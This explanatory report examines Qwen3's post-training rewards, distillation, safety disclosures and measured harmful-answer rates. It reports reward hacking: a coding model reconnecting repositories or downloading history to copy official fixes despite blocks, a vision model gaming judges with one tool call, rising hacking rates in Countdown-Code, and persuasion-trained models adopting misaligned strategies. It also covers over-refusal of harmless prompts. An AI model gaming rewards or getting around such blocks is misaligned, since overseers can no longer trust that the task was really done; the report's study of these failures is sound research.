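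The judge is often weaker than the model it grades, so it needs the reference. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, scored 49.0, while the finished Qwen3 flagship scored 62.9 without thinking and 71.1 with thinking. But the reference only helps with the claims it covers. If the reply adds that the American president was in Berlin that evening, a judge given only the date has to rely on its own knowledge. The team doesn't say who wrote the references, which would matter a great deal if any concerned a disputed political question.

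The third type is a reward model that the team trained on human preference data. It scores responses without a reference answer. It might give one wedding toast 1.8 and another 0.9 because people tended to prefer toasts like the first. The team credits this reward with improving engagement and helpfulness. It published instructions for the people who supplied preferences for Qwen2.5, but not for Qwen3.

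The relative weight of the three types of reward is also unknown. The team doesn't name the algorithm for this stage. If it was GRPO again and each prompt had only one type of reward, dividing by the spread of scores within each group would have cancelled out their scale. A reward's influence would then depend mainly on how many prompts it was used for and how often the answers to the same prompt got different scores.

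### Do good rules prevent reward hacking?

The team writes that well-designed rules can assess correctness "with high precision, preventing issues like reward hacking". High precision means that nearly all the answers a rule accepts are correct, but it doesn't guarantee that the model did the task.

The Qwen team later ran into this problem itself. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes training a programming model to fix real bugs in projects from the code-sharing site GitHub. The main reward depended on whether the model completed the task, which tests could check. Because a project's later history contains the official fix, the team removed the remotes, branches and tags through which a model could reach it. As the model became more capable during training, it learned to get around this by reconnecting the project to GitHub or downloading the history with general-purpose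 network commands.

The team kept the model's internet access on because the model needed it to install packages and read documentation. It blocked any command that combined a link to a repository with a word such as "git", "curl" or "wget", and told the model that the action was prohibited. When the team inspected the model's work by hand, it found that the hacking had effectively stopped.

A copied official fix removes the bug, so it was correct for it to pass the tests. The reward was perfectly precise, but the model could earn it without finding the bug.

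The original setup wasn't well designed, but defending the claim on that basis makes it nearly impossible to refute, because any rule that a model games can be called badly designed afterwards. The blocking rule could be gamed too, since it covers only the tricks the team had seen. I would take the claim to mean only that rules are harder to fool than learned rewards on simple tasks.

 Counting numbered lines leaves a model much less room for tricks than a computer with internet access does.

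Cheating can also spread from one task to another. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained models in an environment where cheating was possible, then tested them on HumanEval. Qwen3-8B's rate of reward hacking on that test rose from 3% after supervised fine-tuning to 17% after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's rate rose from 3% before any of this training to 38% after it. The environment was built to study cheating, so these rates don't predict what happened in General RL. But the models cheated on HumanEval in different ways than in training, which suggests that they had learned something more general than one trick.

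Rule-based rewards can also bias a policy toward one answer format, because rules often reject correct answers in an unexpected form. In *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request* (2026), policies did better when a prompt asked for the format rewarded in training than when it asked for another. A rule that biases a policy too strongly toward one format can therefore damage instruction following, which General RL is also meant to improve.

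### How models game a judge or a reward model

A judge with a reference answer can also be gamed. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes how the Qwen team trained a vision model to use tools while reasoning about images. One model judged whether the final answer was correct, and another judged whether the reasoning was coherent and made proper use of what the tools returned. In early experiments, the vision model learned to make a single tool call regardless of what the task required, and still received both rewards.

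The team added a third reward, which compared the number of calls with a target that another model estimated from the task's complexity. This discourages making only a single call, though a policy could presumably learn to add useless calls until it reaches the target.

A reward model trained on preferences has no reference answer to compare a response with, and a familiar weakness is that it can favor long answers. *Rufus-Air* (2026) trained a policy against the Skywork reward model built on Qwen3-8B and subtracted a penalty that grew with the length of the answer. Its developers had also considered three public preference datasets as sources of prompts. In the dataset with by far the longest answers, both the preferred and the rejected answers received high scores. Long answers may have been better in that dataset, but the pattern is still a good reason to add a length penalty. The Qwen3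 team mentions no such penalty for General RL, although its instruction-following tasks include length limits.

Engagement is a more serious worry because it depends partly on how people react. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) tested an extreme case in which Qwen3 models earned rewards only for persuading. Models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters all used more strategies that the researchers classed as misaligned. In the 8-billion-parameter model, this increase carried over to other persuasion tasks, such as showing a house and giving nutrition advice. Penalizing those strategies and starting from a better-prepared model improved the trade-off between persuasion and alignment.

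Alibaba's reward model scored answers for general preference, a much milder aim than persuasion. The experiments still show why it matters whether anything offsets a reward for engagement. If the reward model didn't learn from the preference data to mark down flattery or false reassurance, the other two rewards would rarely penalize them, because they apply to different prompts.

### Harm, bias and truth

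The team names no reward for harmlessness or debiasing in its description of General RL, though the stage may still have covered them. It sorts the 20 or more tasks into five groups and gives only examples for some groups, so one of the tasks may have concerned dangerous requests. People who compared answers for the reward model may also have preferred harmless ones. Elsewhere in the report, the team says it labelled more than 30 trillion tokens of pre-training text for qualities including safety, and used the labels to filter and mix the text.

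Truthfulness is somewhat better covered. The closest thing to a reward for it is the one for retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. The team rewarded accurate and appropriate answers there to reduce the risk of hallucination (invented content). In the warranty example, suppose the document gives a two-year warranty for the motor and doesn't mention the battery. A model that says the document doesn't cover the battery should score higher than one that makes up a warranty period for it.

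This is faithfulness to a source, which differs from truth when the source is wrong. It also doesn't help with questions that come without documents. For those, grading against a reference answer can reward factual accuracy, but the team doesn't say which subjects the reference answers covered.

### What each stage changed

The team tested Qwen3-32B, which went through all four stages, after the second, third and fourth. An asterisk marks Alibaba's own unpublished tests.

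| Test | Reasoning RL, thinking | Fusion, thinking | Fusion, non-thinking | General RL, thinking | General RL, non-thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mode switching (ThinkFollow*) | – | 88.7 (both modes) | 88.7 (both modes) | 98.9 (both modes) | 98.9 (both modes) |
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 73.0 | 78.4 | 78.4 | 85.0 | 83.2 |
| Length control (LengthCtrl*) | 62.6 | 70.6 | 84.9 | 73.5 | 87.3 |
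| Chat (Arena-Hard) | 86.8 | 89.4 | 88.5 | 93.8 | 92.8 |
| Factual traps (CounterFactQA*) | 50.4 | 61.3 | 64.3 | 68.1 | 66.4 |
| Tool use (ToolUse*) | 63.3 | 70.4 | 73.2 | 85.5 | 86.5 |
| Tool use (BFCL v3) | 69.0 | 68.4 | 61.5 | 70.3 | 63.0 |
| Science (GPQA-Diamond) | 68.8 | 69.0 | 50.4 | 68.4 | 54.6 |
| Mathematics (AIME'24) | 83.8 | 81.9 | 28.5 | 81.4 | 31.0 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench v5) | 68.4 | 67.2 | 31.1 | 65.7 | 31.3 |

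Mode switching shows the clearest effect of a reward. The Qwen team says General RL trained this skill, and the model's score on it rose from 88.7 to 98.9 out of 100 during that stage.

The tool-use results are harder to interpret because general RL added 13 to 15 points on Alibaba's own test but less than two on the public one. Alibaba's test may better measure the stability of tool calls, as the team intended, or it may just resemble the training tasks more closely.

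The test of factual traps consists of questions with a false premise. A made-up example is "Why did Einstein turn down the Nobel Prize?", and a good answer would point out that he accepted it. In thinking mode, fusion raised the score more than General RL did. Fusion is supervised fine-tuning, so the biggest measured improvement in something like truthfulness came from imitating examples. The stage before fusion had trained the model only on solvable problems, which may have taught it that every question has an answer.

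The team acknowledges that thinking mode got worse on the hardest tasks between the second and fourth stages, with mathematics falling by 2.4 points and programming by 2.7. Most of the loss in mathematics came during the fusion stage, even though the team had used the model's own successful answers there to protect its reasoning. The team suspects that training on a broader range of tasks weakened specialized skills, and it accepted this to make the model more versatile. The losses are small, since 2.4 points on AIME is less than one question out of 30.

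None of these tests measures harm or bias, so the table can't show whether General RL made the model safer, less safe or neither.

Compared with the previous generation, Qwen3 seems to have improved more on preference benchmarks than on following instructions. In non-thinking mode, the Qwen3 flagship scored 96.1 on Arena-Hard, against 81.2 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, and 80.4 against 61.8 on a creative writing test. On IFEval, where programs check whether responses follow the instructions, it scored 83.2 against 84.1. The two models also differ in size and pre-training, so these results can't be attributed to the new rewards alone.

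### Distillation in two phases

The six smaller Qwen3 models, which learned by distillation, range from 0.6 billion to 30 billion parameters.

In the first phase, which the team calls off-policy distillation, teacher models answer prompts in both modes and the student learns to imitate the answers. This works like ordinary supervised fine-tuning and gives the student basic reasoning skills and the ability to switch modes.

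In the second phase, on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answers in one mode or the other. At every token, training compares the student's probabilities with those of a teacher, either Qwen3-32B or the flagship, and reduces the KL divergence between them. With p_S for the student's probabilities and p_T for the teacher's, one version is

KL(p_S ‖ p_T) = Σᵥ p_S(v) · log[p_S(v) / p_T(v)]

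where v runs over the 151,669 tokens in Qwen3's vocabulary.

The other version swaps p_S and p_T, and the team doesn't say which it used. The choice could affect refusals, because the version above penalizes a student much more heavily for doing what its teacher almost never would. Suppose a user asks for help with forging a prescription. The teacher starts its reply with "Sorry" 99.9% of the time and "Sure" 0.1% of the time, while the student starts with each 50% of the time. The formula above gives a divergence of 2.76, and the swapped version gives 0.69. As the teacher's probability of "Sure" approaches zero, the first number grows without limit, while the second never exceeds 0.69.

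To compare distillation with reinforcement learning, the team took an 8-billion-parameter model after the first phase and trained it further with each method, using only mathematics and programming prompts. The numbers in brackets are the share of questions the model solved at least once in 64 attempts.

| Training | AIME'24 | AIME'25 | LiveCodeBench v5 | GPQA-Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
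| First phase only | 55.0 (90.0) | 42.8 (83.3) | 42.0 | 55.6 | – |
| Plus reinforcement learning | 67.6 (90.0) | 55.5 (83.3) | 52.9 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
| Plus on-policy distillation | 74.4 (93.3) | 65.5 (86.7) | 60.3 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

Distillation gave better results than reinforcement learning on every test, in a tenth of the computing time. One likely reason is that it provides far more information, since the teacher supplies a full set of probabilities at every token of a 1,000-token answer, while reinforcement learning gives the whole answer one score. The 1,800 hours presumably leave out the time spent training the teacher, which Alibaba had to train anyway.

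The team also concludes that distillation widened the range of problems the student could solve at all, while reinforcement learning did not. The evidence is weak, because the rises from 90.0 to 93.3 and from 83.3 to 86.7 each represent only one more correct answer out of 30 questions.

### Standards that come from a teacher

The team describes no reward for the smaller models, so they learned their standards by imitating a teacher's behaviour. If the flagship learned to keep to a word limit from General RL, or picked up a cautious tone from the preference data, the smaller models could acquire the same habit.

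The small models could also acquire the teacher's faults. If a teacher complies with 5% of a certain kind of dangerous request, a student that matches it perfectly will also comply with 5%. A reward for refusing could lower the rate, but the distillation loss would raise it back to the teacher's level. A student learns a standard directly only from prompts where that standard matters. The team doesn't describe the prompts for the final models, so we don't know whether any invited harmful answers.

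The published scores give some idea of what survives the transfer. These are for thinking mode:

| Model | Role | IFEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | Teacher | 83.4 | 95.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | Teacher | 85.0 | 93.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | Student | 85.4 | 91.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | Student | 85.0 | 85.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | Student | 81.9 | 76.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Student | 72.5 | 43.1 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Student | 59.2 | 8.5 |

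Students with at least 8 billion parameters follow checkable instructions as well as their teachers. Chat scores start to fall at a larger size, probably because a good answer to a hard question takes knowledge as well as style. If judging a borderline request takes similar knowledge, a small model might copy its teacher's usual refusals and still misjudge the difficult cases.

The students do show some caution about harmful requests. In *REACT* (2026), a safety classifier rated between 77% and 82% of the unmodified Qwen3-8B's answers to 273 harmful prompts as safe, with the model in thinking mode. That caution could come from the teacher or from pre-training, and testing Qwen3-32B on the same prompts would help to separate the two.

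### Rewards in later Qwen reports

The Qwen team kept the same basic system in its next reports but changed the rewards. The *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025), on a model for text, images, audio and video, describes only two kinds of reward. One comes from rules, and the other from a judge model that is given a reference answer where one exists. The report doesn't mention a separate reward model trained on human preferences. For general tasks the judge was Qwen3, so one Qwen model's judgments were used directly to train another. The team also repeats its claim that well-designed rules prevent reward hacking.

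In the Qwen3-VL report, published two months later, the team redefined preference alignment as helpfulness, factual accuracy and appropriate style, replacing engagement with factual accuracy. The team also used General RL to correct false assumptions the model had picked up in fine-tuning, with tasks such as counting objects that appear in unexpected numbers and reading difficult clocks.

In the same report, the team describes how mixed languages, endless repetition and formatting errors had become so rare that ordinary reinforcement learning seldom encountered them. The team therefore collected prompts known to provoke these faults and penalized them there. The same method could work well for a model that is rarely harmful, using prompts that provoke harmful answers. For harm, the team instead describes excluding harmful kinds of web documents from the pre-training data and removing fine-tuning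 examples that could produce harmful content. Filtering the fine-tuning data keeps bad answers out, but if it also removes the dangerous questions, the model has fewer refusals to learn from.

Qwen3-Coder-Next is the only later model for which the team names safety as a training aim, again in fine-tuning, where part of the data had "a focus on alignment quality and safety behaviors". A judge model ranked candidate answers by a checklist that included factual accuracy, usefulness and conversational style. In reinforcement learning, Qwen3-Coder-Next also had to write secure code and repair vulnerabilities, a kind of harm prevention that programs can partly check.

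From 2026 on, distillation moved to the start of the process for the multimodal models. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* describes first training specialists in areas such as programming, reasoning, vision and audio, each with its own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and then distilling them into one model. A second round trained the model to answer spoken questions as well as written ones, using its answer to the written version as the target. The final model now learns any standards from the specialists' rewards indirectly, through distillation, as the small Qwen3 models did.

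*Qwen3.8-Omni* (September 2026) lists specialists for instruction following, reasoning, coding, agent tasks, vision and audio, but none for safety. The reinforcement learning that follows rewards accurate and helpful answers, a stable language and persona, and consistency between spoken and written input. For long agent tasks, the reward is determined by what the model achieved "rather than by the model's self-reported completion". Falsely reporting completion therefore earns no extra reward, but the paper doesn't describe a penalty for it, so admitting a failure may earn no more than claiming success.

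Less information is available for comparing the main text models. Alibaba didn't disclose the updated training data and methods of the Qwen3 models it released in July 2025, according to *Qwen3's Agentic Advance*. In its model card for Qwen3.5-4B, Qwen advertises reinforcement learning "scaled across million-agent environments" with increasingly complex tasks, but that description doesn't specify what earned a reward.

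## How much of each recipe concerns values, format and instruction following

The fine-tuning data, preference data, reward criteria and benchmarks for the finished assistants show what the Qwen team trained for and tested. The table below sorts the items the team names in each by the quality they train or test in an answer. "Values" here means harm and bias. Truthfulness shares a column with correctness because developers can often check both in the same way. The table leaves out multilingual data, which could belong in any column. The benchmark rows count the tests in the team's main comparison of its largest model with rival models.

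| Generation and part | Values | Correctness and truth | Instructions and format | Style and general preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2: fine-tuning data | Safety | Coding, mathematics, logical reasoning | Instruction following | Role-playing |
| Qwen2: preference data | Constitutional feedback | Right against wrong solutions, code tests | Programs that check constraints | Annotators' overall rankings |
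| Qwen2: reward criteria | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| Qwen2: benchmarks | A separate test on four kinds of harm | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5: fine-tuning data | None named | Mathematics, coding, logical reasoning, structured data | Instruction following, varied system messages, long outputs | None named |
| Qwen2.5: offline preference pairs | None named | Mathematics, coding, logical reasoning | Instruction following | None named |
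| Qwen2.5: reward criteria | Harmlessness, debiasing | Truthfulness | Part of helpfulness | Helpfulness, conciseness, relevance |
| Qwen2.5: benchmarks | None | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| Qwen3: fine-tuning data | None named | Mathematics, coding, logic, science, question answering | Instruction following, mode flags | Creative writing, role-playing |
| Qwen3: preference data | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Helpfulness and engagement |
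| Qwen3: reward criteria | None named | Checkable problems, tool use, answers from documents | Instruction following, format following | Helpfulness, engagement, style |
| Qwen3: benchmarks | None | 17 | 2 | 4 |

Correctness accounts for between two thirds and just over three quarters of the benchmarks in every generation. The values column changes much more. Qwen2 has entries for fine-tuning, preference data and testing, Qwen2.5 only has its two reward criteria, and Qwen3 has nothing. (The Qwen2.5 team did run safety benchmarks, but on the reward model, not on the assistants.)

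The Qwen3 team used a translated mathematics competition in 55 languages and a reading test in 80. The appendix of the *Qwen3 Technical Report* adds a long-document test and separate results for 12 languages. None of these tests covers harmful requests, which the Qwen2 team had tested in several languages. The report mentions safety only as one of the labels the team gave to pre-training text.

Bias gets even less attention than harm. Qwen2's safety test covered illegal behaviour, fraud, pornography and privacy, but not bias. The Qwen2.5 team made debiasing a reward criterion but reported no test of whether its assistants became less biased.

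The Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 teams tested their base models for truthfulness on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. The Qwen3 team's 15 base-model tests don't include it. The team's closest substitute is an unpublished test of its own, made up of questions with false premises, which at least measures the assistant after post-training.

### What "alignment" means in the results tables

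The results for all three generations include a group headed "alignment". The Qwen team uses the word to mean following instructions and giving answers that people like, whereas someone who knows it from AI safety would expect tests of harmful requests or deception.

For Qwen3, the group consists of IFEval, two tests of general preference (Arena-Hard and AlignBench) and two writing tests. A model could do very well on all five and still comply with harmful requests, such as a request for instructions on forging a prescription.

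These five tests measure more than one quality. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* compares the flagship in non-thinking mode with four other models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o. The flagship led by more than ten points on Arena-Hard but came last on IFEval, and the report counts both as tests of "alignment".

### Why a count of items is not a weight

Harm and bias are two of the six criteria for Qwen2.5's reward, but that count doesn't show how much of the reward they made up. Conciseness and relevance overlap so much with helpfulness that the team could have listed all three as one criterion, making harm and bias two of four without changing the training.

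Items also differ in size. The Qwen2.5 team describes nine areas of work on its fine-tuning data but gives a count for only one, logical reasoning, for which it added 70,000 new queries. If each query produced one example, these would make up at most 7% of the dataset, which has more than a million examples. A safety item would take up one line in such a list whether it contained 500 examples or 50,000.

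Equal amounts of data don't have equal effects. A model may need far fewer examples to learn to refuse an obvious request for a bomb recipe than to get better at competition mathematics. In preference training, the effect also depends on how often the compared answers differ in harmfulness.

The table is therefore better evidence of what the team chose to describe than of what the models learned. The changes between generations are more informative than any single row, since much the same team wrote all three descriptions. The empty cells for Qwen3 have at least three possible explanations. The team may have given values little weight, trained the models on them without describing it, or left them to separate tools.

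### Values may have counted for little

The best evidence for this is how specific the Qwen3 team was about everything else. It built its own tests to track skills such as mode switching and length control from stage to stage. If it was also training the model to refuse harmful requests, it had the same reason to track refusals, especially since rewards for helpfulness and engagement could make them less likely. The Qwen3 Technical Report describes losses in mathematics and programming but includes nothing comparable about safety.

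The team's stated priorities changed too. Its conclusion on Qwen2 listed safety and responsibility among the areas that had received extra attention. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* ends with plans for better pre-training data, improved architecture and training methods, longer contexts, and more reinforcement learning, particularly for agents.

Qwen3 models still decline many harmful requests, so they learned some standards somewhere, possibly in pre-training. The team used Qwen2.5 models to write trillions of tokens of synthetic text, including instructions and question-answer pairs. The Qwen2.5 assistants were trained with harmlessness and debiasing as criteria, so if they wrote some of this text, Qwen3 may have absorbed part of their caution before its post-training began. This is a guess, and text written to teach science or programming would contain few refusals.

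Values don't seem to have been a priority in the reinforcement learning that the team describes, but the evidence doesn't show that they played no part in Qwen3's training.

### Values training may have gone unreported

The absence of safety from these lists is weak evidence that it was left out of training. The Qwen2.5 Technical Report presents its nine areas of fine-tuning as improvements on the previous generation, so safety examples reused unchanged from Qwen2 wouldn't belong among them. Safety could also be one of the reward tasks that the Qwen3 Technical Report doesn't list.

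The team may have kept working on safety after dropping it from its reports, as it did with the overlap between training data and test questions. It published an analysis of that overlap for Qwen2 but, as Stanford CRFM notes, not for Qwen3. It still tried to limit overlap in Qwen3, removing cold-start answers that looked too similar to its validation questions.

Alibaba is also secretive in general. In December 2025, Stanford CRFM, the university's Center for Research on Foundation Models, scored the company's disclosures about Qwen3 on 100 yes-or-no indicators. The points add up to 26. If Alibaba disclosed little about anything, its silence on safety would be unremarkable. The scores for some relevant groups of indicators suggest otherwise:

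| What the graders looked for | Points |
|---|---|
| Training stages and their objectives, architecture, and models it derives from | 5 of 5 |
| Capabilities: what the developer trained for, test results, reproducibility, overlap with training data | 2 of 4 |
| Risks: which ones the developer considered, test results, reproducibility, outside evaluators | 0 of 5 |
| Measures against risks in post-training, and their effect | 0 of 4 |
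| Human-made data: sources, instructions, working conditions | 0 of 3 |
| What the model may and may not do | 0 of 1 |
| Desired characteristics of its answers | 1 of 1 |

Alibaba was quite open about how it built the model and what it wanted the model to be good at, but nothing it disclosed earned a point on risks. It earned a single point for desired characteristics, which the graders summed up as helpfulness and engagement. General secrecy doesn't fully explain the gap, since Alibaba chose what to describe and left out safety.

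These zeros don't show how much safety training Alibaba did, if any. Under the Stanford CRFM rules, a developer earns the points for measures against risks either by describing the measures it takes in post-training or by stating that it takes none, and Alibaba did neither.

Alibaba has made at least one general promise by taking part in China's AI Safety and Security Commitments Framework, which earned it a point. This makes it less likely that the company ignored safety altogether, but it doesn't show how Alibaba trained a particular model.

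My best guess is that some safety data carried over from earlier generations and that the team didn't think it was worth reporting. The report is long and covers word counts and mode flags in detail, so a subject it leaves out probably wasn't central to the team's work.

### Safety may have moved into separate tools

A developer can put some safeguards in a separate filter that checks prompts and answers, adjust that filter for each country or product, and update it without retraining the model. Open weights are another reason not to rely only on safeguards inside the model, because users can remove trained refusals by fine-tuning.

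Stanford CRFM gave Alibaba a point for the protections it offers outside developers, including a moderation service that filters text for pornography, terrorism, advertising and verbal abuse. Alibaba has published no standards for the model, but it has detailed rules for people who use its Qwen Chat website. Users may not generate content for political campaigns, spread misinformation or promote hateful behaviour, and Alibaba says it may use automated monitoring to enforce this. The terms also forbid prompts that are "inaccurate, false, or misleading", which would rule out many honest questions.

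A filter on Alibaba's servers doesn't cover copies of the model that run elsewhere, though. The company released Qwen3's weights under the Apache 2.0 licence, which places no restrictions on use, and anyone who downloads them has to add their own filter. Filters are also poorly suited to bias. They can block an insulting answer, but they will miss a model's tendency to write slightly less warm references for women than for men, because each letter looks fine by itself.

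In autumn 2025, the Qwen team released Qwen3Guard, a family of safety classifiers that rate prompts and answers as safe, controversial or unsafe. The controversial label lets developers decide how strict to be. The team released these classifiers months after Qwen3, so they can't be the reason it described no safety training in May.

The team also used Qwen3Guard to train Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, a version of Qwen3-4B with additional reinforcement learning. The reward combines Qwen3Guard's safety judgement with helpfulness and a penalty for refusing.

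An invented formula shows how three such parts can work together:

R = h − a·u − b·f

Here h is a helpfulness score, u is 1 if a classifier finds the answer unsafe and 0 otherwise, and f is 1 if the answer is a refusal and 0 otherwise. The penalties are a = 8 and b = 3. Suppose a user wants to open a neighbour's front door without a key:

| Answer | Helpfulness (h) | Reward for safety alone (−a·u) | Full reward (R) |
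|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step instructions for picking the lock | 4 | −8 | −4 |
| "I can't help with that." | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| A suggestion to phone the neighbour | 2 | 0 | 2 |

With a reward for safety alone, the refusal scores as high as the useful suggestion. The same would be true for harmless questions, so a policy could earn the maximum reward by refusing everything. Adding a reward for helpfulness puts the suggestion two points ahead, and the penalty for refusing increases its lead to five.

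The penalty can also be too large. If b were 5, the refusal would score −5 and the lock-picking instructions −4. A policy that never came up with the suggestion would then learn to give the instructions. In this example, refusing scores higher than giving the instructions only if b is less than a − 4.

Qwen2.5's reward model had to pick up this kind of trade-off from labelled pairs, whereas here the developer sets it through a and b.

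Qwen3-4B-SafeRL is also mild evidence that the recipe for the original Qwen3-4B, one of the six smaller models that learned by distillation, gave safety less attention than it could have. Alibaba evidently saw room to make that model safer, or at least considered it useful for demonstrating the method. We can't infer much about the flagship from this, because the flagship went through General RL itself.

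### What other developers publish

Outsiders can't calculate the share of safety examples in the post-training data for Qwen2, Qwen2.5 or Qwen3, although they can for Olmo 3. The Allen Institute for AI released the Olmo 3 models in November 2025 together with their post-training datasets.

In Anthropic's older work on Constitutional AI, about 57% of the pairs used to train the reward model concerned harm. That project focused on harmlessness, so the share for a general-purpose assistant would probably be much lower. But two recipes could both list "safety" as a single item even if it made up 1% of one and 57% of the other.

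Test results from before and after safety training would be even more useful, because they measure the training's effect rather than its amount. Stanford CRFM gives developers an invented example of a disclosure that would earn a point, in which the success rate of attacks seeking help with cybercrime falls from 56% to 10%. The Qwen3 team could have provided such results by adding one row to its stage-by-stage table for Qwen3-32B, showing the share of harmful requests refused.

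## How released Qwen models respond to harmful and political requests

Anyone with access to a Qwen model can test its behaviour, including on subjects that Alibaba's reports leave out. Such a test shows the combined result of training, but not which stage or criterion was responsible. If Qwen3-32B declines to help forge a prescription, it may have learned to refuse from examples in its pre-training text, from fine-tuning examples or from a reward model that gave compliant answers low scores. On Alibaba's website, a filter outside the model may have blocked the request. A few experiments narrow the possibilities by comparing a base model with the assistant trained from it, or a downloaded model with the hosted version.

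### Qwen2's own safety test

The Qwen2 team collected prompts that often get harmful answers from language models and sent them to three assistants in several languages. The table shows the percentage of answers that were harmful. Mixtral is an open-weight model from the French company Mistral.

| Subject | Qwen2-72B | GPT-4 | Mixtral-8x22B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal behaviour | 0.00 | 0.00 | 6.87 |
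| Fraud | 2.41 | 3.40 | 8.49 |
| Pornography | 22.91 | 23.63 | 33.82 |
| Privacy | 2.47 | 3.37 | 15.03 |

Qwen2-72B did clearly better than Mixtral and about as well as GPT-4. The team doesn't publish the number of prompts, so its leads of about one point over GPT-4 could be chance. The zero rate of harmful answers on illegal behaviour may also understate the true rate. If the test had 300 prompts in that category, a model that answers 1% of such prompts harmfully would still have about a 5% chance of giving no harmful answers.

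The test had no matching set of harmless prompts, so a model that refused everything would have scored 0.00 on all four subjects. It also combined the results for all languages into one figure per subject, which could hide a weakness in any one language.

### Harmful requests to Qwen3

Researchers have tested Qwen3 more thoroughly, partly because users can turn its thinking mode on and off. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) tested three Qwen3 assistants on 2,000 harmful queries from WildJailbreak, a public dataset in which many requests disguise their purpose. A safety classifier from Meta judged the answers.

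| Model | Harmful answers without thinking | Harmful answers with thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 35.4% | 41.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 32.3% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 30.9% | 41.5% |

Qwen3-32B gave about 212 more harmful answers with thinking on than with it off. With 2,000 queries, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than three percentage points, so the effect is clear for the 8B and 32B models and borderline for the 14B.

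Qwen3's recipe may explain the gap. The thinking examples in its fusion stage came from problems with checkable answers, so few, if any, could have been refusals. Any refusals in that stage's data were probably in the non-thinking half. Qwen3-32B is the only one of the three models that went through this stage itself, and it has the largest gap. But three models are too few to establish a pattern, and the later General RL stage trained both modes.

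Other results on thinking are less consistent. *SafeRBench* (2025) also compared Qwen3's two modes and found that thinking increased risk in the 0.6-billion-parameter model, reduced it in mid-sized models and increased it again in the 235-billion-parameter flagship. The paper attributes the flagship's result to a tendency to help with everything, which made its unsafe answers easier to act on. In *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025), thinking had a mixed effect on most of the reasoning models tested. The models usually recognized in their written reasoning that a request was controversial, but many of their answers still gave a lot of detail. Reasoning may therefore help a model both notice a danger and write a more useful harmful answer, and which effect is stronger probably depends on the prompts.

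The choice of prompts also changes the overall rates. In *ThinkSafe* (2026), the unmodified Qwen3-14B averaged 17.4% harmfulness and Qwen3-32B averaged 19.7%, roughly half their rates on WildJailbreak alone. In thinking mode, Qwen3-8B gave unsafe answers to about a fifth of the REACT prompts, compared with 41.4% in the WildJailbreak test. Neither figure shows how often the model gives harmful answers in ordinary use, because real users don't send harmful requests in the proportions of either dataset.

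These figures cannot be compared with Qwen2's table to tell whether Qwen became safer or less safe, because the prompts and judges differ and a dataset of disguised requests is meant to be difficult. Answering that question would require running the same prompts through the assistants of all three generations.

CAICT, a Chinese government-affiliated institute, has come closer to a common test. In July 2025, it published safety evaluations of 15 models, nine of them from the Qwen family, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. It rated one model's risk as controllable, three as low, nine as medium and two as high, but anonymized most of the results. Only four models received the two best grades, controllable and low, so at least five of the nine Qwen models were rated medium or high.

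### Refusing harmless requests, and social bias

A developer can easily reduce harmful answers by making a model refuse more. ThinkSafe retrained Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B on plain refusals and tested them on XSTest, a set of prompts that includes harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. The retrained models refused 35.2% and 39.2% of the harmless questions. These figures are for the retrained models, not the ones Alibaba released, but they show why Alibaba later added a penalty for refusals when it trained Qwen3-4B-SafeRL.

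They also show that a combined safety score can hide whether a model answers harmful prompts or refuses harmless ones. Suppose one model answers 30% of harmful prompts and refuses no harmless ones, while another answers no harmful prompts and refuses 30% of harmless ones. Both have an average error of 15%, but only the second might refuse a nurse's harmless question about drug doses.

Tests of harmful requests also can't show whether Qwen2.5's debiasing criterion reduced gender or racial bias, because social bias usually appears in answers to harmless requests. Researchers have tested how models treat different countries by using prompts that differ in a single detail. These tests are closer to the criterion's other two examples, nationality and politics.

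### What the base models already do

Some of a Qwen assistant's caution may come from pre-training. *Safety Mid-Training* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested three Qwen3 base models before any fine-tuning. On average across seven sets of harmful prompts, the 1.7-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers to 30.4% of prompts, the 4-billion model to 34.1% and the 8-billion model to 25.4%.

Some of the remaining answers were probably harmless only because they were useless, since the smallest model averaged 29.8 on tests of general ability. But the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 70.3 and still had the lowest rate of harmful answers, so incompetence probably isn't the whole explanation. These rates don't measure how much Alibaba's post-training added, because the tests of the finished assistants used different prompts and judges.

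Zhao and colleagues then trained the models further with GRPO. Models that started from the ordinary base lost substantially more safety when trained on general prompts alone than when the training included safety data and safety rewards. The experiment shows that a developer can weaken a model's caution without rewarding harmful answers. Qwen3's second stage also had no described safety reward, but it may not have caused the same loss, because it was short and later stages followed.

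### The rules for public AI services in China

Alibaba's public services in China must comply with the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and prevent content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability. They must also prevent discrimination, including by ethnicity, belief, country, sex and age. Qwen2.5's debiasing criterion is similar but also includes politics.

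The Measures apply to services offered to the public in China. They don't cover a company abroad that downloads Qwen's weights and runs them on its own computers. Within China, providers must register with the Cyberspace Administration before launching to the public, and 611 services had done so by November 2025, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*.

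A national standard on the basic security requirements for such services, GB/T 45654-2025, has applied since November 2025. It is formally voluntary, but it tells providers how to assess a service. It grew out of a technical document of February 2024, which already touched every stage at which a model could acquire political standards:

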